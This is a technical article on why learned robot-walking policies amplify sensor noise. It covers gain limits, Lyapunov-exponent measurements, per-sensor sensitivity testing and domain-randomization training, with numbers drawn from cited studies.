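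A body that topples on its own is even harder to control. Dahleh and colleagues describe a "waterbed effect", in which a controller that suppresses disturbances in one frequency range amplifies them in another. If the system is stable without control, suppression and amplification balance on a logarithmic scale. Amplification outweighs suppression in an unstable system, and the imbalance grows the faster the system diverges without control.

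Åström (2019) names two bad properties of feedback in the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*: it feeds measurement noise into the system, and it may cause instability. In *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, Kretchmar (2000) observes that a more aggressive controller generally performs better but operates closer to instability. A hand-tuned controller with k = 1.9 would shake as badly as a learned one.

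### An upper limit on the damage

A real policy has dozens of inputs and reacts more strongly in some postures than in others, so no single k describes it. Theorists instead use the policy's highest possible gain, called its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a range of inputs.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CMR*, use such limits to analyse a humanoid robot with noisy sensors. Imagine two copies of the robot that start in the same state, one with perfect sensors and one whose observation error is never larger than δ. Let e(t) be the distance between their states at step t. The policy's gain is at most M, so their actions differ by at most

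M [e(t) + δ]

The physics has Lipschitz constant L, which means that the next states differ by at most L times the sum of the state difference and the action difference:

e(t+1) ≤ L [e(t) + M e(t) + M δ] = L(1 + M) e(t) + L M δ

Write g for the growth factor L(1 + M). Starting from e(0) = 0 and applying the inequality t times gives

e(t) ≤ L M δ (g^t − 1) / (g − 1)

If the reward also has a Lipschitz constant, L_r, the differences in reward over H steps add up to at most

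lost return ≤ H L_r M δ (g^H − 1) / (g − 1)

The theorem in *CMR* has the same form but a smaller growth factor. It bounds the lost return to the order of H L_r L^H · M δ, so errors grow by a factor of L per step. The proof in the appendix starts correctly, with an action difference of M[e(t) + δ], but the next line omits the M e(t) term, as does the line on rewards.

The missing term describes the feedback itself, which is how the policy reacts to the state error that earlier noise has caused. Without this term, the bound fails for the one-variable robot. With k = 2.5, the robot's lean alternates from side to side and grows by a factor of 1.45 per step, so a constant sensor error of δ produces a lean of more than 100 million δ after 50 steps. The printed recursion, with L = 1.05 and M = 2.5, puts the error at no more than about 550δ. The corrected recursion, with g = 3.7, holds. The correction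 also strengthens Zeng and colleagues' case for limiting the policy's sensitivity, because M now appears inside the exponential as well as in front of it.

Another, smaller mismatch is that the theorem describes the gap between the current policy and an optimized one, but the proof compares the same policy with and without noise. The proof therefore bounds how much performance a given policy loses to noise, but not how well the policy performs without noise.

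Even the corrected bound can be far larger than the actual error. For k = 1, it allows an error of about 10^16 δ after 50 steps, or one second at a typical policy rate, but the lean never exceeds 1.05δ. The bound adds the sizes of the body's toppling and the policy's reaction as if they always pushed the same way, whereas in a working controller they oppose each other. It also assumes that the noise, the physics and the policy are all at their worst at every step. Contact with the ground makes L large for a legged robot, because a tiny difference in height can decide whether a foot lands or swings past.

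The bound can't rank policies either, because its value is best for a policy with M = 0, which ignores its sensors. A robot running such a policy is unaffected by sensor noise but falls over.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained policies

A measurement along the robot's actual motion avoids much of this pessimism. Start two simulated runs in almost identical states, separated by a tiny distance, and watch how that distance changes. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is its average exponential rate of growth:

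λ = lim (1/t) ln( |difference at time t| / |initial difference| )

In this limit, the initial difference goes to zero and the time goes to infinity. The runs converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. If they separate exponentially but remain within a bounded region, the motion is chaotic. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the Lyapunov time as 1/λ, which is roughly how long predictions of the state remain useful.

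Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this measure to trained controllers. They used seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. On each task they trained SAC, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the task and trains its policy on the model's predictions. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds and used a controller that took no actions as a baseline.

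To estimate the exponents, they displaced the state by 0.0001 units along each of its dimensions and followed the displacements for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they rescaled the displacements and made them perpendicular again, to keep them from all lining up with the fastest-growing direction. They repeated this from 20 starting states. The procedure gives one exponent per dimension, and the sum of the exponents is positive if a small volume of states grows and negative if it shrinks. They classify a system as chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative.

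The no-action baseline had an exponent of zero on every task. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the point mass and both pole tasks, where the reward favours holding a fixed position. Dreamer V3's exponents were slightly positive even there, at 0.015 to 0.033. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms had positive exponents. Dreamer V3's exponent on the walking task was 0.161. If this is a rate per control step, an error doubles about every four steps.

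They tilted the torso of a SAC-controlled walker by 0.0005 degrees at the start and changed nothing else. After about 50 steps, its motion had clearly diverged from the untilted walker's, and its total reward also differed considerably. This timing is plausible, because an error of 0.0005 degrees growing at Dreamer's rate reaches one degree in 47 steps. Like states, rewards from nearby starts converged in the simple tasks and diverged in the walker and cheetah tasks.

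One false reading has the same effect as such a tilt because it changes one action, which slightly displaces the next state. Young and Pugeault conclude that stability can't be guaranteed on the complex tasks because the system can't correct itself after a single inaccurate observation. Their measurements are useful, but this conclusion is too strong.

### Chaotic walking without falling

The baseline is a walker that takes no actions, so it collapses and lies on the floor, and nothing makes two fallen robots move apart. Its exponent of zero therefore doesn't show that the bodies are naturally steady and that the policies made them chaotic. A fairer baseline would be another controller that walks.

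Standing upright is unstable in itself. Open-loop exponents describe how errors grow when the actions do not respond to them. In the one-variable example, the open-loop exponent is ln 1.05, about +0.05, whatever the gain. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated agents only for seeking states with large open-loop exponents. Four jointed systems, including a triple pendulum, swung themselves up and stayed up, reaching at least 98% of their full height. Small errors grow fastest in upright poses, so every controller of a standing robot has to control a body that already magnifies errors.

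Chaotic motion can also score well. Dreamer's walking policy earned 949 of 1,000 possible points with an exponent of 0.161, and its standing policy earned 973 with an exponent of 0.169. Negative exponent sums mean the motion shrinks toward a limited set of states. If all of those states are sound walking postures, it may not matter which one the robot is in at a given moment.

Drift in gait phase also adds to the measured distance. If two walkers have the same steady gait but one is half a step ahead, their joint angles differ greatly even though both are walking well. Drift at a constant rate makes the distance grow in proportion to time, which contributes only about ln(1000)/1000, or 0.007 per step, over a 1,000-step measurement. That is too little to explain an exponent of 0.161. But step timing may be sensitive to small errors, in which case the exponent is truly positive even though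 each step is sound.

Engineers remove phase from the test by looking at the robot once per stride, for instance whenever the left foot lands. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes the method. A function P, called the return map, takes the robot's state at one landing to its state at the next. A repeating gait corresponds to a state that P maps to itself. The gait is stable if and only if all eigenvalues of P's linear approximation at that state have a magnitude below one, so that small deviations shrink from stride to stride.

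Talele and Byl (2019) studied a learned gait this way in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, five years before the exponent measurements. They used PPO to train a simulated two-dimensional biped, 1.6 metres tall and weighing 70 kg, with a reward for forward speed and a small penalty on torque. Over 250 undisturbed gait cycles, the robot did not fall, and its state at landing stayed within a bounded region but never settled into a repeating pattern. They describe the gait as apparently both chaotic and stable, in the sense that the robot never falls.

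Then they pushed the biped's torso with 1,000 N for 0.008 seconds, enough to change its speed by about 0.11 m/s. With a 60% chance of a push in each cycle, the robot lasted 32 steps on average. A second policy, trained with random pushes, lasted about 10,467 steps under the same conditions, more than 300 times as long. Both gaits were chaotic when undisturbed, so the difference could not have been predicted from the lack of a repeating pattern. These results come from one policy of each kind, selected as the highest-scoring of several, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken too seriously.

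The opposite also occurs. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured exponents for SAC and PPO on the walker and on a simulated humanoid, again with three seeds. The table lists their results beside the earlier ones for Dreamer V3. The two sets come from different simulator versions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Task | Dreamer V3 (2024) | SAC (2026) | PPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
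| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Humanoid, stand | – | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, walk | – | 0.192 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, run | – | 0.206 | 0.010 |

A robot that fails in much the same way every time has a low exponent, so a low exponent alone doesn't show good control. PPO had a far lower exponent than SAC on the humanoid, but the PPO humanoid had not learned to walk. It earned 28 points out of 1,000 on the walking task, while SAC earned 920.

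Chaos can do harm, however. Young and Pugeault report that the unstable dynamics under SAC often made the humanoid fall. When they trained the SAC policy further, to follow its own best run, the exponent for walking fell from 0.192 to 0.003 and the score rose slightly, to 940. Walking evidently doesn't require strong chaos. The further training did much less for PPO, and on the walker's walking task the PPO exponent rose a little.

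A negative exponent doesn't prove that a controller rejects noise well either. For the one-variable robot, λ is ln|1.05 − k|, which gives −0.05 at a gain of 0.1 and −0.16 at 1.9. The high-gain controller is more stable by this measure, yet it passes eleven times as much noise. This is because the exponent measures how quickly one small error fades, not how large an error the policy creates from each new false reading, and real sensors deliver new errors at every step.

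### Evidence for and against since 2024

Later measurements have also given positive exponents for trained walkers, but those measurements come from the same two researchers. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, Young (2026) repeats that learned policies "frequently induce chaotic state dynamics" and argues that this keeps them out of real-world use. Talele and Byl provide independent support, although they judged chaos from the pattern of landings and did not compute exponents.

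Other learned controllers do settle into regular motion. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) describes a one-legged hopping robot with four rotors, commanded to travel at 1.5 m/s and hop 0.4 metres high. A plot of its height against its vertical speed converges to a single closed loop. This is a limit cycle, a repeating motion that the robot returns to after small deviations. The plot leaves out the robot's other states, so it is weaker evidence than a full set of exponents. The robot's reward was also shaped around the physics of hopping, which may be why the motion is so regular.

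In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured negative exponents in policies with memory. They started pairs of runs a tiny distance apart and followed them for 1,000 steps. Trained policies converged across several tasks, training methods and network types, while untrained random networks diverged. The trained policies also returned to the same cycle after a larger disturbance, so training a neural policy doesn't inevitably produce chaos. But the tasks were mazes and simple video games, with no body to keep upright, and Li and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to regular episode restarts, which a robot walking through a gusty field doesn't have.

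Researchers therefore disagree less about whether chaos occurs than about how common it is and how much it matters. Some now try to design controllers that rule it out. For example, *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a quadruped's policy together with a mathematical certificate that nearby trajectories converge at a guaranteed rate.

### How training raises the gain

An engineer who tunes a hand-written controller chooses the gain k and can see its value. A neural policy's gain is spread over thousands of weights, changes with the robot's posture, and is a by-product of the reward and simulator used in training. Several common features of training increase this gain.

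The most obvious cause of excessive gain is a simulator without sensor noise. In the one-variable example, the lean from steady wind is d/(k − 0.05), so without noise, more gain always reduces the lean until the gain reaches the stability limit. With noise as large as the wind, the best gain is about half that limit. Young and Pugeault trained their 2024 policies without observation noise. SAC and PPO vary their actions at random during training, but this doesn't replace sensor noise, because it disturbs the body and leaves the readings exact. The policy therefore doesn't learn to rely less on them.

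Without a penalty on abrupt actions, training also does not favour gentle corrections. Adding one helps less than one might expect if the simulator is noise-free. In steady wind with perfect sensors, the one-variable controller's action settles to a constant at any stable gain, after which a penalty on changes is zero. With noise, the action at k = 1.9 changes by 14σ per step and the penalty takes effect. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) are sceptical of these penalties in general, noting that their effect depends heavily on the other reward terms and is rarely sufficient.

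They also identify a cause specific to reinforcement learning. Many algorithms train the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly, but the critic's estimates contain errors. If it overestimates the value of one extreme action in one state and a different one in a neighbouring state, the policy learns to jump between them. On a real robot, noise moves the observation back and forth between these states, which makes the motors jitter. A controller derived from equations of motion has no comparable source of accidental gain.

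The reward can also leave much of the motion unspecified. Young and Pugeault point out that the standard reward for the humanoid's walking task constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed. The reward is the same whether the arms swing regularly or flail, so training doesn't push the policy to damp errors in the arms. Their explanation fits the negative exponents that SAC and TD3 reached on the point-mass and pole tasks, where the reward effectively fixes the whole state. It doesn't explain why Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on those tasks.

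The evidence against rewarding speed is weaker. With SAC and PPO, the walker's exponent rises from standing to walking to running, but with Dreamer V3 it falls. Faster motion also causes harder impacts with the ground, which magnify errors whatever the policy's gain, and the exponent doesn't separate the effect of impacts from the effect of gain. Rewarding only speed does clearly produce poor gaits. When Shah and colleagues rewarded a simulated walker and a hopper only for forward velocity, the robots bounced and scooted along the ground.

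Chaos can then make training less reliable. Suppose that a small change in the policy alters the motion by an amount that grows as e^(λt). Its effect on the discounted return is at most of the order of Σ γ^t e^(λt), which is finite only if λ is below −ln γ. Tao Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) showed in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that when λ is larger, the return can be a fractal function of the policy's weights, so rough at every scale that the gradient which training tries to follow does not exist. Training then gets little dependable information about which of two similar policies is calmer. Young and Pugeault used γ = 0.99, which puts the threshold at about 0.01, and Dreamer's exponents on the walker tasks were more than ten times that.

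Teams that put policies on real robots already avoid some of these conditions. The T1's training, for instance, includes sensor noise, delays, pushes and a penalty for changing actions, all of which discourage high gain more than the benchmark tasks did. Published Lyapunov exponents for policies trained this way are hard to find, so the measurements so far describe benchmark controllers and probably overstate the chaos in a walking policy trained for hardware.

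## Measuring how sensitive a given policy is to each sensor

Anyone with a policy and its simulator can measure the policy's gain, which cannot be read from its weights. The usual method is to corrupt one channel of the observation at a time. A channel is the group of numbers from one sensor or estimate, such as the twelve joint angles or the direction of gravity.

### The test procedure

A sensitivity test uses the same task (terrain, commands and pushes) and the same random seeds for clean and corrupted runs, so that each pair of runs differs only in the sensor fault. The task has to include situations in which the sensor matters. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), a legged robot without its upper front camera still did well on most terrains but struggled to climb high obstacles, so a test on easy ground alone would have made the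 camera look unnecessary.

The next step is to add white noise to one channel at rising levels. The noise used in training is a convenient unit. Fan and colleagues tested one fixed quadruped policy over 1,000 simulated runs, raising the noise in its velocity estimate from the usual training level (up to 0.1 m/s and 0.2 rad/s) to 400% of that level. Success fell by 51.7% when the policy's ground distances came from a map built partly from those estimates, and by 24.3% when they came from sensors in the feet. The foot sensors don't depend on the velocity estimate, so the 24.3% loss probably arose because the policy also receives velocity directly. An error in one estimate can therefore reach the policy both directly and through the map, and a tester has to decide whether to corrupt both inputs.

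Testing a policy at only one noise level can miss a weakness, as an experiment with TopA, a 20 kg biped, shows. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the simulated robot's velocity commands as it tried to walk forward at 0.5 m/s. They tested two policies 100 times at each noise level, one with ordinary training and one with extra training against a network that generated harmful disturbances.

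| Noise in commanded turning rate (rad/s) | Success, ordinary training | Success, extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 79% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 73% |

The policies look equally good at the lowest noise level. At the highest, noise in the commanded linear velocity reached 0.7 m/s, more than the walking speed, so the robot often received a command to reverse. A policy that responds quickly to such commands will fall more often than a sluggish one, so the test penalizes responsiveness as well as fragility. Unlike sensor errors, command errors are not affected by the robot's motion. An engineer could remove many of them by smoothing the command before it reaches the policy.

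Three measurements are useful at each level: the change in action, the tracking error and falls. The change in action comes from giving the policy the clean and the corrupted observation at the same moment and comparing its outputs. Comparing actions from two separate runs doesn't work, because with a positive Lyapunov exponent the runs diverge even after a tiny fault. Tracking error and falls require full runs, scored against the simulator's true state.

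The next step is to repeat the tests with bias, delay and dropout. The ranges used to train a 31-joint humanoid in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) can serve as test levels. The robot's joint-angle readings have new noise of up to 0.01 radians at each step, a bias of up to 0.05 radians that lasts the whole episode, and a delay of up to two steps. The bias can be five times as large as the noise, so a test with white noise alone would miss most of the error.

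A test can make a policy look more robust than it is if it applies a fault to only some of the values the sensor affects. If the observation contains the same quantity twice, for instance as a position and as a distance from the robot, the fault has to change both. If the policy has memory, a bias has to appear in all the past observations too. A joint encoder fault has to be applied to the PD controllers as well as the policy, because the controllers use the encoder readings directly.

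The last step is to compare the results with those of a controller that ignores the channel, ideally a policy retrained without it. Replacing the channel with its average value is quicker, but the policy has never trained on that input, so the result reflects both the loss of information and the policy's response to an unfamiliar input.

*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) made this comparison for a robot hand. Its policy was trained with 1 cm of noise and kept more than 60% of its performance at 3 cm. But on a task with a syringe, large constant offsets made it perform worse than a policy that used only the hand's own joint sensing, so the extra input did more harm than good.

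### The Jacobian as a local measure

The change in action for a small change in each input forms a table of derivatives called the policy's Jacobian. Its entry for action j and input i is

J_ji = ∂a_j / ∂o_i ≈ [π_j(o + ε e_i) − π_j(o − ε e_i)] / 2ε

where π_j is the policy's j-th output and ε e_i changes only the i-th input, by ε. The right-hand side, a finite difference, needs two evaluations of the network per input. Software for training neural networks can also compute the exact derivative.

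Jacobian entries for different sensors have different units, so each must be multiplied by its sensor's typical error before they can be compared. Suppose a knee target moves by 0.5 radians per radian of measured joint angle and by 0.02 radians per rad/s of measured joint speed. These gains are invented, but the humanoid's training noise is 0.01 radians for angles and 1 rad/s for speeds. The angle error then shifts the target by up to 0.005 radians and the speed error by up to 0.02 radians, four times as much, even though the speed entry is 25 times smaller. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations σ_i, their combined effect on action j has standard deviation √(Σ J_ji² σ_i²).

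The step ε should be about as large as the sensor's real error, because a much smaller step can miss a nearby jump in the policy's output. States in which the action has reached its limit should be left out or reported separately, because the policy seems insensitive there only because the action can't go past that limit.

A large Jacobian entry isn't necessarily a defect. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) interprets the entries for a learned flight controller as local feedback gains, and the versions with higher gains tracked their targets better.

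### Why the local measure can mislead

The Jacobian describes one step, whereas sensor errors act through many. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) writes the sensitivity of a later state to an earlier one as a product of derivatives, one per step, each covering the physics and the policy together. Let A be the derivative of the next state with respect to the current state, and B the derivative with respect to the action. If A, B and J stay constant and the policy observes the whole state, a single sensor error n at step s changes the state at step t by

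(A + B J)^(t−s−1) B J n

J appears twice, because the policy first turns the error into motion and then reacts to that motion.

In the one-variable robot, A is 1.05, B is 1 and J is −k. Lowering the gain k from 1.0 to 0.1 cuts the policy's sensitivity, as measured by its Jacobian, to a tenth, but a constant sensor bias then moves the robot almost twice as far. The effect of each false reading shrinks by only 5% per step at a gain of 0.1, compared with 95% at 1.0, so the effects of successive readings add up.

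*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) reports a similar result for robot arms. The policies learned from human demonstrations of two simulated tasks, one of them picking up a can, with various amounts of noise in the object's measured position. Malili shifted that measurement by 5 millimetres each way and recorded the policies' response. On the can task, one type of policy responded about a quarter as strongly when trained with 12 millimetres of noise as when trained without noise.

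Malili then ran the policies with a constant 10-millimetre offset in the reading. All 24 noise-trained policies followed the offset further than the local measure predicted. Of the 15 that passed Malili's competence checks, 8 followed it almost completely.

This is because the policies learned to rely on the arm's own position to locate the object. In the demonstrations, a person who could see the object steered the arm, so the arm's position was a good clue to where the object was. When the policy steers, a false reading pulls the arm off target, and the arm's wrong position then reinforces the error.

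Policies with lower local sensitivity also performed worse. With perfect readings, the policies of that type trained with 0, 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise picked up the can in 100%, 88%, 65% and 22% of runs. The amount of training noise predicts these success rates as well as the local measure does, so low sensitivity may not be the cause of the poor performance. Malili did not test walking robots, but a walking policy's joint angles and previous action also result from its own earlier outputs, so the same effect could occur in walking.

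### A comparison with a robot that ignores its sensors

An extreme version of the comparison controller ignores every channel. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint of a simulated robot in a fixed rhythm:

q_des(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here a is the size of the swing, b is its centre, and φ is its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, which lets the leg swing forward and push back at different rates. A search program tuned about a dozen such numbers using only the total score of each episode.

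The team compared these oscillators with SAC, PPO, DDPG and ARS (which searches for simple linear policies) on five standard tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. They trained each method for a million steps with ten random seeds.

| Task | SAC, mean score | Oscillators, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 10,538 | 2,400 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,241 |
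| Walker (two legs) | 3,192 | 1,508 |
| Swimmer (no legs) | 240 | 356 |

SAC beat the oscillators on every task except Swimmer and had the best score of all the methods on three tasks. Raffin and colleagues then corrupted the first number in the observation by adding Gaussian noise of increasing intensity, fixing it at zero, or fixing it at five. In a separate test, they pushed the robots in random directions with a force of 5 N, with a 5% chance of a push at each step, or about 50 pushes per episode.

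SAC's score fell quickly under noise and under both failures. PPO and ARS held up best among the learned policies but also lost performance. The noise and failures didn't affect the oscillators because they don't use the reading, but the pushes lowered their scores.

The team also trained SAC with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the same reading. This version learned to ignore the reading and largely avoided the damage. A policy therefore didn't need the reading to score well, and the original SAC policies had become sensitive to it for no benefit.

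The experiment covers only one input, and the fixed value of five is a harsh test. Raffin and colleagues describe the input as the position of the end-effector, but in most of these tasks it is a height in metres, and a body height of five metres is far outside any value the policies had received. The results provide little evidence of how the same policies would respond to a faulty joint encoder or gyroscope.

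The test also favors the oscillators because it left the PD controllers' own angle readings intact. A broken encoder would disturb a real robot running the oscillators too.

The team also tried both controllers on a real, cat-sized quadruped with springs between its motors and legs. The task was to run forward as fast as possible for five seconds, and the team averaged ten runs. SAC reached 0.81 m/s in simulation but 0.04 m/s on the real robot, a loss of 95%. The oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36 m/s, a loss of 35%. SAC's commands changed too rapidly for the real legs to follow usefully.

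This comparison deliberately left out domain randomization and a reward for smooth motion, so it shows what happens without the precautions that most hardware teams take. The simulator also left out the motors' dynamics, and the team did not test how much of SAC's drop in performance came from sensor errors. The oscillators cannot replace feedback because, as Raffin and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot respond to a push or recover from a fall.

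### Signals a policy uses and signals it needs

SAC relied on a useless input, which shows that measuring which inputs a policy uses doesn't reveal which ones it needs. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied both in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*. They trained policies for a simulated A1 quadruped to stand up after a fall, to trot and to bound, using nine kinds of signal with 64 numbers in total.

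To rank the signals, they used integrated gradients, a method from image recognition. For input i,

G_i = Σ_j | (o_i − o_i⁰) × average of ∂a_j/∂o_i |

The average covers 25 points on a straight line from a baseline observation o⁰, here all zeros, to the actual observation. Averaging avoids a weakness of the plain Jacobian, which can be near zero where the output has levelled off, even if the input caused it to level off.

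Four signals accounted for about 80% of the total: joint angles, the direction of gravity, linear velocity and turning rate. The ranking was similar across several training runs, on rough ground and at different stepping rates. It did not include the clock signal that sets the rhythm. In a separate analysis, the clock signal had a share of 28% in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any sensor signal. This is consistent with the respectable scores of Raffin and colleagues' oscillators, which rely on rhythm alone.

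Yu and colleagues then retrained the robot with only the signals from this group that mattered for each skill. The new policies reached 94.7% of the original performance in standing up, 99.1% in trotting and 93.7% in bounding. Policies that received only the other five signals reached just 11.7% of the original speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. The four signals are clearly valuable, although the policies with fewer signals started their training from hand-picked poses rather than the random ones used for the originals, which could have raised their scores somewhat.

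Integrated gradients is less suitable for predicting damage from sensor faults. It multiplies by the factor (o_i − o_i⁰), so an input that stays near zero gets a low score no matter how strongly the policy would react to a change. For example, sideways velocity ranks near the bottom during straight walking, but a false reading of 0.3 m/s could make the robot step sideways. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each score by the sensor's noise as a fraction of its range, which accounts for noisy sensors but leaves (o_i − o_i⁰) in the score. Multiplying the Jacobian by the expected error gives a better first estimate of a fault's effect.

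The ranking also depends on the robot and its inputs. *HWC-Loco* (2025) applied a similar analysis to a humanoid's recovery policy. The most influential input was an encoding of the zero moment point (the point on the ground about which the contact forces have no tipping effect), followed by estimated velocity. Software has to compute both, so estimation errors would affect the most influential inputs.

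### Reading the results

If one channel causes most of the damage, the next step is to retrain the policy without it or with heavy noise on it. If performance holds, as it did for SAC, the channel can be left out. If performance collapses, the channel has to stay, and the robot needs better calibration, a second sensor, or a network that estimates the signal from more reliable ones.

If a policy's actions change rapidly from step to step, running it with perfect observations shows whether sensor noise is the cause. Any rapid changes that remain come from the policy itself, so a better sensor won't fix them, and the training needs a penalty on abrupt actions or a limit on gain. If the actions are smooth without sensor noise, the gain is too high for that sensor. A low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, can help, but it adds delay and the policy may adapt to it. In the flight-control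 study, training with such a filter raised the policy's local gains, so it is worth measuring the Jacobian again after adding one.

If bias harms a policy but white noise does not, adding more white noise in training is unlikely to help. The engineer can instead estimate the bias and subtract it, or train with errors that persist. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, used persistent errors to train a dancing Unitree G1 humanoid whose estimates of its own position drifted. After training with ordinary noise, the robot finished its routine only on a foam mat with a person steadying it. After further training with drift-like errors, it danced unsupported on a hard floor for 22 seconds before falling. In simulation, the further training raised its position error from 0.13 to 0.53 metres, which Shehata expected because the policy now relied less on the position estimate. The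 robot tests took place on different floors and in different sessions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

If a sensor error does more harm at higher speeds, that suggests the policy is using old data. In *PROOF* (2026), a real legged robot climbed stairs in every trial with blank or noisy depth images. When the images were blended with earlier ones, it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. Five trials per speed is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a blended image partly shows the stairs where they were a moment ago, and a faster robot has moved farther since then. Fresher data or a slower walk should therefore help more than a less noisy camera.

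If no channel seems to matter, test the policy with pushes before calling it robust. The oscillators pass every sensor test too.

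## Training with random and worst-case disturbances

Most teams prepare a policy for wind and sensor errors by simulating both during training. The training program can draw the disturbances at random, as in domain randomization, or search for the ones that do the most harm within a set limit. The random method is far more common for policies used on real robots.

### Domain randomization step by step

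Let p stand for everything the simulator varies, such as mass, friction and delay, and let P be the distribution from which the program draws it. Domain randomization maximizes the return averaged over that distribution:

J = E_p [ E( Σ γ^t r(t) | p ) ], with p drawn from P

Thousands of simulated robots usually train at once, each with its own p, and the program repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each episode, draw the properties that would stay fixed during a real walk: masses, friction, motor strength, delay and constant sensor offsets.
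2. At every policy step, add fresh noise to the observation. Every few seconds, push the robot.
3. Update the policy on the pooled experience of all the robots.
4. If the training uses a curriculum, widen the ranges in P as the policy improves.

The policy doesn't receive p, so without memory it has to use one behaviour that works across the whole range. A policy with memory can infer part of p from how the robot responded to recent actions. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, gave their policies ten recent observations and an encoder for a longer history. Without the encoder, policies trained with existing methods drifted badly on the real robot.

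That robot, TOCABI, is a humanoid that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 100 kg. The table shows the ranges the team used for ordinary domain randomization. The team listed sensor noise but gave no values for it, so the last two rows come from the 31-joint humanoid in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design*.

| Quantity | Range | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default | TOCABI |
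| Mass of each link | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default | TOCABI |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default | TOCABI |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 10 ms | TOCABI |
| Push | Sudden horizontal velocity of up to 0.5 m/s | TOCABI |
| Joint-angle error | Noise up to 0.01 rad, constant offset up to 0.05 rad | 31-joint humanoid |
| Joint-speed noise | Up to 1 rad/s | 31-joint humanoid |

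The centre of each range should come from a measurement or the manufacturer's data, and its width from how uncertain that value is. For forces, the robot's strength also limits the maximum. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, capped the pushes on a simulated Unitree Aliengo quadruped at 100 N for this reason.

They also found that training collapsed when they drew forces from the full range of 0 to 100 N from the start, presumably because a robot that can't walk yet learns little from being knocked over. A curriculum that steadily raised the upper limit from 0 to 100 N over the whole of training solved this. For terrain, they made the ground harder or easier depending on how far the robot walked.

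In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) used a curriculum with pushes from six directions to train a policy that adjusts the footholds and rhythm of a conventional quadruped controller. In simulation, the policy and controller together survived 77% of a grid of disturbances, compared with 50% for the controller alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum, and the policy's control over foot placement contributed most to survival.

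### Random torques in place of random physics

Setting a range for every parameter takes work, and some simulators don't let the user change the parameter that matters. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, leave the physics alone and add a random torque at each joint:

τ = k_p (q_des − q) − k_d q̇ + τ_random

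The program redraws the random torque τ_random at every motor-control update in half of the simulated robots, and draws it once per episode and holds it constant in the other half. This method, called extended random force injection (ERFI), has only two settings to tune, the maximum size of each kind of torque.

A constant torque shifts a joint's resting angle by τ_random/k_p. With the ANYmal quadruped's k_p of 80, a constant torque of 20 N·m shifts the angle by 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees, much as a heavy load or a badly calibrated encoder would. The redrawn torques make the joint reach its target a little early or late, which resembles variation in motor delay and friction.

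The team tested the policies in a second simulator, where ANYmal had to climb 50 random staircases under each changed mass, friction or external force. Policies trained with redrawn torques alone did worst. When the mass changed, ERFI's success rate was on average 53% better than theirs. ERFI also roughly matched a policy trained with extensive randomization and a learned model of the motors. Training with constant offsets alone worked about as well as the mixture, so the offsets probably account for most of ERFI's benefit. The policies then walked on real ANYmal and Unitree A1 robots.

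Campanaro and colleagues decided against applying random forces to ANYmal's trunk because, when those forces exceeded 5 N, the policy learned to hop on all four feet at once. This gait resisted disturbances but wasted energy. Long and colleagues trained with trunk forces twenty times as large and did not report hopping. Their reward penalizes vertical speed, which may have prevented it.

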